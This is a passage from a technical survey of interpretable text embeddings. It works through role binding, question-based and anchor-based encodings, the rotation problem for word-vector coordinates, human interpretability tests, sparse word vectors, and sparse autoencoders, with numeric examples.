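We find the agent by multiplying each row of the sum by the agent vector, entry by entry, and adding the products. The top row gives 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 3, and the bottom row gives 4/3 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. The result, (3, 0), is the vector for "dog". This step, called unbinding, works because the agent vector's dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with the other role vectors, so everything except the agent cancels out.

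No single coordinate of the sentence code is readable. The 3 in the first position is 1 from the dog as agent plus 2 from the biting, and nobody could tell that from the 3 alone. But a person can use the code's structure to split a similarity score by role. "Man bites dog" has the same two rows in the opposite order, and the cosine between the two sentences is 18/36 = 0.5. The shared action contributes all of that score, and the agents and patients each contribute nothing. An average of the three word vectors would give the two sentences a similarity of 1.

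So a formula can produce readable structure even when the individual coordinates aren't readable, which supports Schmitz's general position. His own word vectors could serve as fillers. With three roles and 512 coordinates per word, a sentence would take 1,536 numbers, and a reader could unbind the agent and then decode its spelling with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But Harmonic Token Projection has no comparable operation within a word, so someone who wants only the first letter generally has to decode the whole word.

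Smolensky's grids grow quickly. Words of 300 numbers and ten roles need 3,000 numbers, and a clause inside a clause multiplies this by ten again. In the 1990s Tony Plate introduced holographic reduced representations, which keep the length fixed by replacing the grid with a circular convolution:

(f ⊛ r)ₖ = f₀rₖ + f₁rₖ₋₁ + … + fₙ₋₁rₖ₋ₙ₊₁

where positions that run off one end of r continue from the other. Unbinding then returns the filler plus noise. With random vectors of 512 numbers and three bound pairs, the recovered agent should have a cosine of about 0.5 with "dog" and close to 0 with unrelated words. Software can therefore find the right word by comparing the result with a list, but it does need the list.

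Neither method decides which word is the agent. For "the man was bitten by the dog", a person or program has to work out that the dog did the biting before using the formula. If a learned parser gets this wrong, unbinding will cleanly return the wrong agent. Choosing the roles is also difficult for anything longer than a simple sentence, such as a forty-page tenancy judgment.

### Yes-or-no questions as coordinates

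A newer approach assigns each coordinate a yes-or-no question about the text and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. Vinamra Benara and colleagues introduced a version called QA-Emb in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024). A large language model (LLM) writes questions suited to a task, then an LLM answers every question about every text. Their main task was to predict scanner recordings of people's brain activity from the language they were hearing. The vectors are quick to search because they hold only zeros and ones, but computing a vector with d questions takes d calls to the model.

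In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that when they prompted a model with sample texts and sample questions, many of the questions it wrote were generic, and the answer was yes for too many texts. They instead use contrastive question generation, which asks the model for questions that separate one group of texts from similar ones. In their example, the group is whales and dolphins. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from both, though the answer would also be yes for bats.

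Sun and colleagues started with 6.8 million texts, computed their vectors with AnglE, and sorted them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from its nearest neighbours and 18 from elsewhere. It had to write ten questions with the answer yes for the first 6 texts and no for all the others. They then tried each question on new texts and scored it by

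quality = (share of yes answers inside the cluster) − (share of yes answers outside it)

A question's score is the share of yes answers among five texts from inside a cluster minus the share among five from outside it. Four yes answers inside and one outside give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a question that always gets a yes scores 0. Keeping up to four of the best questions per cluster and removing near-duplicates left 9,614 questions.

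A question scores higher under the formula when it separates clusters determined by AnglE, a learned encoder. The questions are in plain English, but they mark distinctions the encoder had already made. Five texts on each side is also a small sample, although having to test thousands of questions limits how thorough each test can be.

Answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of a standard search collection would cost about $245,000 with GPT-4o-mini, by Sun and colleagues' estimate. To avoid this, they had it answer each question for only 1,000 texts and trained a small classifier per question to imitate the answers. Each classifier takes the AnglE vector of a text and outputs a probability of yes:

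aᵢ(t) = 1 if pᵢ(AnglE(t)) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is 0.5 by default. Using classifiers brought the cost down to about $41. It also means that GPT-4o-mini doesn't read the text when the finished system, CQG-MBQA, encodes it. AnglE reads the text instead and turns it into 1,024 unlabelled numbers, which are the classifiers' only input.

### How many answers a person has to read

Sun and colleagues measure interpretability by cognitive load, which they define as the number of questions with a yes for both texts:

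cognitive load = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_mv_m

where u and v are the two vectors of zeros and ones. If the vectors are (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1), the load is 2. A person who wants to know why two texts are similar would have to read that many questions.

CQG-MBQA has an average load of 449 questions over seven similarity datasets. At ten seconds per question, reading them all would take about 75 minutes for one pair of sentences. Each shared yes adds the same amount to the sum of products, so no question stands out as the main reason for the score. The average load is 1,467 when the questions are generated by QA-Emb's method and answered by the same kind of classifiers, and 6 for word counts.

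Wang and colleagues estimate from Sun and colleagues' graphs that reducing the number of questions to 1,000 would cut the load to about 43 and lower the average similarity score from 77.6 to about 75. But an encoding with a low load isn't necessarily readable. A vector of all zeros has a load of 0, and a random table with few ones would also have a low load. The load counts the items in an explanation but doesn't measure whether they are true or whether anybody understands them.

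Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to shorten the explanation without removing questions from the vector. They sort the same collection of texts into 40 broad clusters, split each into five, and repeat the split twice more, with contrastive questions at every level. Deeper levels have more specific questions and more of them, with 861 at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

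They then link each question to a broader one from the level above. A language model turns both questions into statements, and another model estimates the probability that the specific statement implies the general one. The broader question with the highest probability becomes the parent. When a person asks why two texts are similar, the software takes the questions that both texts answer yes to, replaces each with its parent, and lists each parent once. The similarity score still comes from the detailed questions, so shortening the explanation doesn't reduce accuracy.

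Some parent questions summarise the specific questions below them poorly. In many of the comparisons between levels, over 67% of the specific questions imply the broader one according to the model, but a sizeable minority may not. In Oda and colleagues' example, the parent of a question about "health or medical conditions" is "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" For an article about grief counselling, the correct answers could be yes to the specific question and no to its parent.

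How specific the questions need to be depends on the task. On the seven similarity datasets, the average score rises from 66.9 at the broadest level to 74.3, 78.8 and 79.3 as the questions get more specific. The last step adds about 10,000 questions and raises the score by only half a point. Detail matters more in search, where the averages for the same four levels are 6.4, 16.7, 27.3 and 31.6. Oda and colleagues also drew random samples of the more specific questions to match the size of the broader sets, so that they could separate the effect of detail from the effect of having more questions. With a strict threshold for yes, the broad questions tended to do better on similarity, because the answer to most of the specific ones was no for nearly every text.

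### Similarity to sample texts

Wang and colleagues' encoding, LDIR, replaces questions with sample texts, called anchors. Each coordinate is the cosine between the new text and one anchor, as measured by a learned encoder:

sᵢ(t) = cos(Enc(aᵢ), Enc(t))

They choose 200 or 500 anchors from the same 6.8 million texts by repeatedly adding the text farthest from those already chosen, so the anchors cover a wide range of subjects. In their example, the title of a paper on recognizing names in text scores 0.76 against an anchor on a closely related subject and 0.36 against one about antennas. The title of a paper on antenna design scores 0.39 and 0.66 against the same anchors.

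These values are more detailed than yes-or-no answers, so a few hundred are enough, but their descriptions are vaguer. Two texts can be similar in topic, style or purpose, and a coordinate of 0.66 doesn't show which. The lawyer who wanted to know why her search tool scored two cases as it did would now have 500 similarity scores to explain instead of one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relatedness to an anchor is less direct and explicit than an answer to a question, and that LDIR sacrifices some interpretability.

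A variant of LDIR, intended to make the coordinates more specific, uses four encoders, each trained on a different task, such as recognizing sentiment or grammatical sentences. With 200 anchors per encoder, it has 800 coordinates with somewhat clearer meanings. It averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, compared with about 81 for ordinary LDIR.

Another of their tests shows how much the method depends on the learned encoder. They replaced the encoder's cosine with measures computed directly from the text's surface. The average similarity score was 18.0 with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, and 22.3 with a measure of overlap, compared with 82.8 with AnglE's cosine. A vector of distances to 500 anchors, computed by a published formula, is as explicit as anything in Schmitz's method, and every coordinate has a name, but it is nearly useless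 for judging similarity.

LDIR mostly rewrites AnglE's vectors in terms of named anchors, which doesn't make AnglE's behaviour any easier to explain. Once every vector is scaled to length 1, each LDIR coordinate is a weighted sum of AnglE's 1,024 coordinates, with the anchor's vector as the fixed weights. With 1,024 anchors whose vectors are linearly independent, one could recover the scaled AnglE vector exactly.

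### What the names cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested most of these encodings on the same seven similarity datasets, including STS-B, and on six search datasets. The similarity scores below are average Spearman correlations times 100. The search scores, out of 100, measure how well each method ranks relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Encoding | Coordinates | Similarity | Search | Cognitive load |
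|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.22 | 23.95 | 6 |
| QA-Emb questions with trained classifiers | 10,654 | 65.20 | 17.19 | 1,467 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 | 449 |
| LDIR with AnglE | 200 | 81.99 | 45.57 | not applicable |
| LDIR with AnglE | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 | not applicable |
| LDIR with AnglE, top 25 values set to 1 and the rest to 0 | 500 | 75.87 | not listed | 14 |
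| AnglE itself | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 | no named parts |

For the QA-Emb row, Sun and colleagues adapted Benara and colleagues' question-writing prompt for general texts and used their own classifiers to answer the questions. The row therefore doesn't test the full original method.

Using named coordinates lowers similarity scores surprisingly little. LDIR scores about 3 points below AnglE and CQG-MBQA about 8 below, and both score far above plain word counts, largely because AnglE supplies their input. On search, CQG-MBQA scores barely half as much as AnglE. BM25, a purely lexical method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words extra weight, scores 43.23. That is well above CQG-MBQA and comes within 4 points of LDIR. Matching on shared words might therefore give the lawyer both better search results and a better explanation.

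Opitz and colleagues think question-based vectors fall short of the best learned encoders because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for all texts. The results on search tasks fit this explanation. Thousands of general questions may be enough to show that two passages are both about blood pressure medication, but a search often depends on the name of one particular drug.

### A name is a claim about the text

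Anyone can check a word-count coordinate by looking for the word in the text. A coordinate named "Is the research based on data collected from human participants?" is harder to trust, because a classifier computed its value from the text's AnglE embedding. The classifier may have learned to detect something that usually goes with human participants, such as medical vocabulary, and could then output "yes" for a trial on mice.

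The explanation of a similarity score would still be faithful in one respect, since the score does come from the shared yes answers. But a person reads "both studies used human participants" as a statement about the studies, and that statement could be false. The step that produces the answers is opaque, even though the later comparison of them is transparent.

Sun and colleagues did measure the first step. On texts held back from training, their classifiers gave the same answer as GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time, though always answering no would have scored 88%. Taking GPT-4o-mini's answers as correct, the classifiers found 97% of the yes answers, but only 74% of the yes answers they gave were right. This matters because explanations of similarity consist entirely of yes answers shared by two texts. If errors on the two texts were unrelated, only about 55% of the shared answers would be right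 for both. The true figure is probably higher for similar texts, since a correct yes for one makes a correct yes for the other more likely.

GPT-4o-mini is also an imperfect standard. It supplied the questions, the answers used to filter them and the training data, so its consistent mistakes would not show up in the 96% figure. Human readers would be a more independent check.

Even the published examples contain doubtful answers. Sun and colleagues compare a study of cocoa flavanols in elderly people with a study of dark chocolate and blood pressure. The answer to "Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health?" is yes for the chocolate study and no for the cocoa study, though most readers would probably say yes to both. In Oda and colleagues' example, one text is the search query "what level is blood pressure too low". Their system answers yes when asked of this query, "Is the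 article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" These are only two examples, but anyone can spot the problem by reading the text and the question.

Tuning the threshold τ only for benchmark scores can make the names less accurate and the system's explanations worse. Oda and colleagues got their best results on similarity, clustering and search with τ at about 0.3. At that setting, a coordinate can be 1 even if the classifier's probability of yes is only 31%. Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the vector may have a yes where a person would answer no.

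Named coordinates can be misleading even without a trained model. *A Purely Distributional Embedding Algorithm* (2026), a preprint without peer review, describes a method that sorts a text's sentences into clusters, starting from frequent words, and gives each word a coordinate for its weight in each cluster. The method is a borderline case between analytic and learned encodings because it has no trained parameters and always gives the same result for the same text, but a different text would produce different clusters and so different coordinates. The only test used 300 sentences from a book by the physicist David Bohm.

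A reader can trace each coordinate to a set of sentences, which is an advantage over an unlabelled dimension, but the names aren't consistent. The third cluster, which grows from the word "movement", is named "Fragmentation" in one list of its vocabulary and "Structure" in a later one. The preprint also presents its similarity scores as a good match for word meanings, although "person" and "desk" have a cosine of 0.95, perhaps because both belong to the leftover cluster, which holds 78 of the 300 sentences.

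Benara and colleagues accept that question-based vectors need a model that can answer faithfully, and they recommend using fairly strong models and only questions that those models answer accurately. Sun and colleagues regard 96% agreement as good enough for the classifiers to replace the more expensive model, and they let users raise the threshold to get fewer yes answers to read. Oda and colleagues inspected samples of their questions and agree that a more comprehensive human evaluation is needed. Wang and colleagues also leave human evaluation of LDIR for later work.

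People can catch these errors, which is a point in favour of named coordinates. The answer to "Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health?" can be wrong, because people understand the question and can check the answer against the text. A description such as "the sine of the remainder on division by 7" is always correct for Schmitz's vectors, but readers can't compare it with the meaning of the text.

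Checking such claims would take fairly little work. Two people could independently answer a few hundred of the questions that the system marks yes for both texts, and researchers could report how often the people agree with the system and with each other. To test whether a classifier uses the right cue, researchers could change only "elderly patients" to "elderly mice" in a set of abstracts. If the classifier still answered yes to the question about human participants, that coordinate would need a different name.

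## Learned dense vectors and why their single coordinates have no fixed meaning

CQG-MBQA and LDIR both compute their named coordinates from AnglE's 1,024 unnamed ones. Researchers have tried the simpler approach of interpreting the unnamed coordinates directly in many learned vectors, for example by checking what the texts with high values on one coordinate have in common, and have usually found little. For the older word vectors, there is a mathematical reason.

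### The rotation argument

word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words, known as its context vector. GloVe fits them by minimizing

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

where Xᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, wᵢ is a word vector, cⱼ is a context vector, bᵢ and dⱼ allow for how common each word is, and f keeps rare pairs from having too much influence. The vectors enter this formula only through the dot product wᵢ · cⱼ, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Any change that keeps all the dot products the same therefore gives an equally good solution.

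| Vector | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| lorry (word) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (10, 0) |
| truck (word) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (8, 3) |
| road (context) | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine of lorry and truck | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The rotated vectors are the original ones turned anticlockwise by about 53 degrees. In both versions, the dot product with "road" is 10 for "lorry" and 11 for "truck", so J is the same. The cosine between the two words is also the same, but the individual coordinates are different. Someone who had named the second coordinate from its original values would have no reason to expect the name to fit the new ones. With 300 coordinates, specifying a rotation takes 44,850 angles, so the range of equally good solutions is very large.

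Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the freedom is even wider than this. Doubling the first coordinate for words and halving it for contexts leaves the dot products at 10 and 11 but raises the cosine between "lorry" and "truck" to 0.94. They argue that one embedding may beat another on a similarity test largely because of which solution its training happened to reach. Penalizing long vectors in both sets rules out such stretching and leaves only rotations. Further conventions, such as ordering the coordinates by size, can narrow the choice to a single solution, but they don't make its coordinates any more readable.

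This is why researchers usually analyse word vectors through quantities that rotation preserves, such as distances and cosines, as *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes. Rotating all of Schmitz's vectors together would likewise leave his similarity scores unchanged, because they are cosines between vectors. The rotation would mix the sines and cosines that define his coordinates, so the scores don't depend on whether each coordinate still matches its definition.

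### What can make some axes special

The argument so far concerns the objective, but the result also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the numbers step by step. With plain gradient descent, rotating the starting vectors rotates the final ones in the same way. This isn't true of Adam, which most large language models have used, because it scales the step separately for each coordinate. On its first step, Adam moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of (5, 0) gives a step in the direction (1, 0). Rotating that gradient as in the table gives (3, 4), but Adam's step is then in the direction (1, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), which is the rotation of (1, 0).

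Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this by training copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside the attention heads. The copies diverged on Adam's first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Other experiments rotated a model's parameters before training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam then trained a small GPT-2 model significantly worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that the original axes help Adam train transformers but matter much less for ResNets, a type of image-recognition network.

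The network's own layers can also favour certain axes. Layer normalization subtracts the average and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that neither operation is compatible with an arbitrary rotation. So the simple argument doesn't fully apply to BERT or AnglE.

None of this shows that the favoured axes mean anything to a reader. GloVe is normally trained with AdaGrad, which also scales each coordinate separately, yet GloVe's coordinates are still hard to interpret. Even under Adam, as Singh notes, the order and signs of the coordinates remain arbitrary. A label for coordinate 12 would therefore not carry over to a second training run from a different random start.

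### Meaning in directions and distances

Although single coordinates are hard to read, the space as a whole has a lot of structure. In a famous example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". This works equally well after a rotation, because rotating the three word vectors before combining them gives the same result as rotating afterwards. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, measured 88% accuracy on a standard set of such analogies with fastText, a collection of pretrained word vectors. The usual software makes the test easier by excluding the three question words from the possible answers.

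People can also choose a direction and name it themselves. Draw a line from the vector for "small" (s) to the vector for "large" (l), then find how far along it another word w falls:

position = (w − s) · (l − s) / |l − s|²

If "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (4, 6), then on the line from "small" to "large", a "mouse" at (2, 2) has position 3/25 = 0.12 and an "elephant" at (3, 6) has position 22/25 = 0.88. In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues used lines like this to order animals by size, and many other things by other properties, and the orders often agreed with people's ratings. The line has a clear name because a person chose its ends, but we still have to test whether it tracks size, as we do with a question-based coordinate.

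Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for readable axes without predefined categories. The sum of many unrelated influences tends to follow a bell curve. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) found that the values of 255 of the 300 coordinates in its GloVe vectors were statistically indistinguishable from a bell curve, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that each of these coordinates mixes many things. ICA first rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out, then finds the rotation that makes the distributions of the coordinates least like bell curves. Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues showed in 2023 that the top words on many of the resulting axes share an obvious theme, and that similar axes appear in embeddings of different languages. This would be hard to explain if the people labelling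 the axes had only imagined the themes.

### Testing coordinates with people and with word lists

Almost anyone can find a theme in a few words shown together, so claims about readable coordinates need a fairer test. The most common one is word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models. People see several words that rank high on a coordinate, plus one that ranks low, and try to pick the outsider. It is easy to pick "banana" from a list with "henceforth", "herein", "thereof" and "hereby", but people can only guess when the top words have nothing in common.

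Templeton made each question from four of a coordinate's top words and one outsider from its bottom half, and gave it to three online workers. Random guessing would pick the outsider 20% of the time. For fastText's coordinates, workers picked it 31% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 34%. So a few coordinates may be somewhat readable, but most apparently are not.

Word intrusion needs new human answers for every coordinate. To avoid this, Şenel and colleagues collected 6,559 words in 110 human-made categories, such as cooking, metals and geography, mostly from educational word lists. Their score for coordinate i and category j is

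score = 100 × (number of category words among the top 5n words) / n

where n is the number of words in the category. They also calculate it for the bottom 5n words, since a coordinate can represent a category with negative values, and keep the higher figure. If a category has 20 words and 12 of them are among a coordinate's top 100, the score is 60. Each coordinate gets the score of its best category, and the embedding gets the average over its coordinates.

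| Vectors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 12.0 |
| GloVe projected onto category averages | 51.5 |
| GloVe recombined with weights fitted to each category | 71.3 |

Random vectors score above zero because the method picks the best of 110 categories at both ends of each coordinate. GloVe scores only a little higher. Some of its coordinates have a clear focus, such as the second, which mostly represents sciences. But the 45th combines housing, rooms and sciences, and the sixth represents many categories weakly. The score of 71.3 is much less impressive than it looks, because Şenel and colleagues built those vectors from the same categories they used to score them. They did check separately that the fitted weights could find category words held back from the fitting.

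The category score can also miss themes that aren't on its list. People immediately notice the legal tone shared by words like "henceforth" and "hereby", but a list of topics may have no category for it. Word intrusion would detect this theme, but it also tests only the extremes of a coordinate and doesn't show whether people understand a value in the middle.

Schmitz reports neither test for Harmonic Token Projection. People would probably do no better than chance at word intrusion on its coordinates, because the highest-scoring words on a coordinate usually share only a remainder, which people can't see.

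### Sparse word vectors before sparse autoencoders

One way to get readable coordinates is to make the training objective depend on the choice of axes. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues introduced non-negative sparse embeddings, learned from counts of words occurring together, in which no coordinate is negative and most of a word's coordinates are zero. These two conditions rule out most rotations. Rotating (5, 0) clockwise by about 53 degrees gives (3, −4), which has a negative coordinate. Rotating it counterclockwise by the same angle gives (3, 4), whose coordinates add up to 7 instead of 5, so a penalty on the sum of their absolute values favours the original.

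Manaal Faruqui and colleagues showed in 2015 that existing dense vectors could be rewritten in this way. Their method represents each word as a combination of a few directions from a learned set, which contains more directions than the original vectors have coordinates. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with SPINE, which passes word vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct its input from few active units. The directions have no names in either method, so a person still has to label each one by looking at the words that score highest on it.

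Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) instead named the coordinates before training in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. They took groups of related words from Roget's Thesaurus, gave each group one coordinate, and added a penalty to GloVe's objective that shrinks as a word's value on its group's coordinate rises. Before weighting, the penalty for a listed word is 0.5 at a value of 0 and about 0.09 at a value of 1. Related words outside the thesaurus group also tend to get higher values on its coordinate, because GloVe's original objective still pulls similar words together. Şenel and colleagues report that this made the coordinates more interpretable without lowering scores on similarity and analogy tests.

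Templeton used other words as the directions, so that every coordinate has a name from the start. The method selects 3,000 common words, adds 11 vectors for grammatical properties such as being a noun or a plural, and finds the coefficients x that minimize

|v − (x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + …)|² + α(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

where v is the word's fastText vector and the b's are the vectors of the selected words. The grammatical parts come out first, by a separate calculation. A larger α leaves fewer nonzero coefficients. Apart from its grammatical parts, "carbon" comes out as 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.30 × fossil + 0.13 × wood + 0.11 × global + 0.10 × atoms, plus some smaller terms. Most of "tornado" also makes sense (0.72 × hurricane + 0.28 × typhoon), but it includes 0.23 × tractor and −0.10 × opium.

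In word intrusion tests, people were right 80% of the time with these coordinates and 77% with Faruqui and colleagues' method. Showing the coordinate's name as a hint raised the 80% to 84%. But the names weren't always good descriptions. In a classifier for film reviews, the coordinate named "shall" had an unexpectedly large positive weight. Its top words were ones like "henceforth" and "herein", so it seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone.

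Whether a readable sparse version can adequately replace a learned vector depends heavily on the task. With about 20 nonzero coefficients per word, accuracy on analogies fell from 88% to 20%. Converting the sparse vectors back into dense ones raised it only to 33%, so the sparse vectors had lost much of the information. But on film reviews, a simple classifier was right 86.5% of the time with the sparse vectors and 85.4% with the originals.

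### Coordinates in BERT, and a model built from senses

Newer work has looked for meaning in the coordinates of contextual models, where the rotation argument is weaker. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) used a language model to write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The sentences in each pair differ in only one respect, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. Karwa and Singh then ranked the 768 coordinates of BERT's averaged vectors by how consistently they differed within pairs and how much they helped a classifier distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

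For most properties, a classifier needed fewer than 12 of the highest-ranked coordinates to reach at least 95% of its accuracy with all 768. It needed 4 for factuality ("is red" against "could be red"), 8 for polarity ("passed" against "failed"), 19 for intensifiers and 25 for definiteness ("the" against "a"). Karwa and Singh conclude that some properties are robustly encoded in distinct coordinates, and they found similar results for GPT-2 and another encoder, MPNet.

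This is good evidence that individual BERT coordinates carry usable information, but it doesn't show that they have fixed meanings. Coordinate 180 got a perfect score of 1.0 for definiteness, yet the classifier needed 24 others to come close to full accuracy. The scores are rescaled to put the best coordinates near 1, so they rank coordinates rather than measure how well each one works alone. The top coordinates for negation also predicted polarity with 89.5% accuracy, so they aren't specific to the word "not". One check would be to rotate all the vectors at random and repeat the search. If a dozen rotated coordinates did as well, BERT's own axes would not be special. The paper doesn't include this comparison, and it leaves the effect of removing the top coordinates to future work.

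iBERT builds separate parts into the model before training. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, give every token in the vocabulary eight "sense vectors", which are the same in every sentence. The vector for a token in context is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens in the sentence:

oᵢ = Σ αₗᵢⱼ c(xⱼ)ₗ

Here c(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of token j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its nonnegative weight. A reader can split the final vector into eight parts and remove any of them. But a transformer computes the weights, so it is still hard to see why the senses are mixed as they are, and the coordinates inside each sense vector have no names.

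After training on pairs of texts with matching or contrasting styles, iBERT scored 38.3% on STEL, a test of recognizing style separately from content. A similarly trained BERT scored 31.6%. Anand and colleagues then matched each sense to the styles that activated it most and removed one sense at a time. If a sense encodes a style, removing it should bring texts with that style closer to texts with the opposite style. The table shows the average distances before and after removal for four of the eight senses.

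| Sense removed | Styles matched to it | Distance for those styles | Distance for other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capital letters, text emojis | 0.725 to 0.321 | 0.390 to 0.250 |
| 2 | humour, sarcasm, metaphor | 0.563 to 0.310 | 0.412 to 0.299 |
| 3 | lower case, misspellings | 1.333 to 0.469 | 0.414 to 0.324 |
| 7 | determiners, certainty | 0.353 to 0.328 | 0.488 to 0.347 |

Sense 3 fits its description well because the distance fell by 65% for its own styles and 22% for the others. Sense 7 does not, with decreases of only 7% and 29% respectively. Anand and colleagues report much smaller effects on unrelated styles, presumably because they average the percentage changes instead of the distances, so increases for some styles can cancel decreases for others. By either measure, some senses are far more specialized than others.

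iBERT's results also depend heavily on its training data. When the only labels showed which texts had the same author, its accuracy at separating opposite styles fell from above 90% to 8.0%, compared with 27.5% for BERT. Dividing a vector into parts lets a person inspect them, but they will match human concepts only if training favors that match.

### Using a formula to explain a learned vector

A formula can also help us understand vectors it didn't produce. Unlike Schmitz's formula, which is true of his vectors by definition, a formula proposed for a learned vector is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

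In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy and colleagues tested whether Smolensky's role-binding scheme describes the vectors of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They first chose a set of roles, such as "first digit" and "second digit". They then fitted a vector to each digit and each role, so that the sum of the bound pairs came as close as possible to the network's own vector for a sequence. For the sequence 4, 7, 2, the approximation is

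M(4 ⊗ first + 7 ⊗ second + 2 ⊗ third)

where M is a fitted matrix that converts the result to the right length. The structure of this formula is fixed in advance, but its numbers are learned, so it is only partly analytic.

Researchers can test the approximation by giving it to the decoder, the part of the network that turns vectors back into sequences. If the decoder still produces 4, 7, 2, the approximation has kept the information required to reproduce the sequence. Researchers can then compare different sets of roles to learn how the network represents order, for example by counting from the left, counting from the right or using positions in a tree. McCoy and colleagues found that such formulas closely approximated networks trained to reproduce sequences.

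For four sentence encoders trained on ordinary sentences, a formula that ignored word order approximated the learned vectors nearly as well as formulas with more elaborate roles. The sentence vectors were largely bags of words, though they were built from learned word vectors that can place "doctors" near "physicians", which Schmitz's codes can't do. McCoy and colleagues concluded that existing training tasks may not be enough to make sentence encoders learn robust structure.

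A close approximation could still miss how the network uses its vectors. In 2020 Paul Soulos and colleagues, including McCoy and Smolensky, addressed this with a method that learns the roles instead of having a person choose them. They applied it to a network that translates simple commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. They edited the network's vectors by subtracting one word bound to its role and adding a different word bound to the same role. The network's output changed as the formula predicted.

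## Sparse autoencoder features as a learned vocabulary for embeddings

McCoy and colleagues had to choose a set of roles before they could fit their formula to a network's vectors, but for most text embeddings there is no obvious set to choose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that SPINE used on word vectors, doesn't need one because it learns the parts from a large collection of vectors. Researchers have since trained much larger SAEs on the internal vectors of language models and, more recently, on finished text embeddings.

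### More features than coordinates

The case for SAEs usually starts from the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. Texts can be about many thousands of things, but an embedding may have only 1,024 coordinates. A network could represent them all by giving each thing its own direction instead of its own coordinate. Only 1,024 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so, and the overlaps do little harm as long as each text uses only a few directions.

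If the hypothesis is right, it explains why single coordinates are so hard to interpret. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes each feature as spread over many coordinates, with each coordinate contributing to many features.

Suppose an embedding with two coordinates represents three topics, with the directions (1, 0) for contracts, (0, 1) for housing and (−0.8, −0.6) for sport. A text strongly about contracts and housing might be 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), and a match report might be 2 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (−1.6, −1.2). The first coordinate depends on both contracts and sport, so neither topic alone describes it. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the three topics from the two coordinates.

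### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the embedding x into a longer list of activations h, one for each feature, and the decoder uses h to build an approximate copy of x:

h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of learned weights, bₑ and b_d are learned constants, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the copy is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

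If the encoder in the example uses the same three directions as the decoder and its constants are zero, it takes the dot product of x with each direction and replaces any negative result with 0.

| Text | Embedding | Activations (contracts, housing, sport) | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease agreement | (4, 3) | 4, 3, 0 | (4, 3) |
| Match report | (−1.6, −1.2) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| Footballer's contract | (−0.6, −1.2) | 0, 0, 1.2 | (−0.96, −0.72) |

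The first two copies are exact. The text about the footballer's contract is 1 part contracts and 2 parts sport, but the two directions partly cancel, so the SAE misses the contracts feature. Such interference is common with only two coordinates. With 1,024, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a text can have several active features without much interference.

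Training adjusts the weights to make the copies accurate while keeping most activations at zero. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the squared error:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

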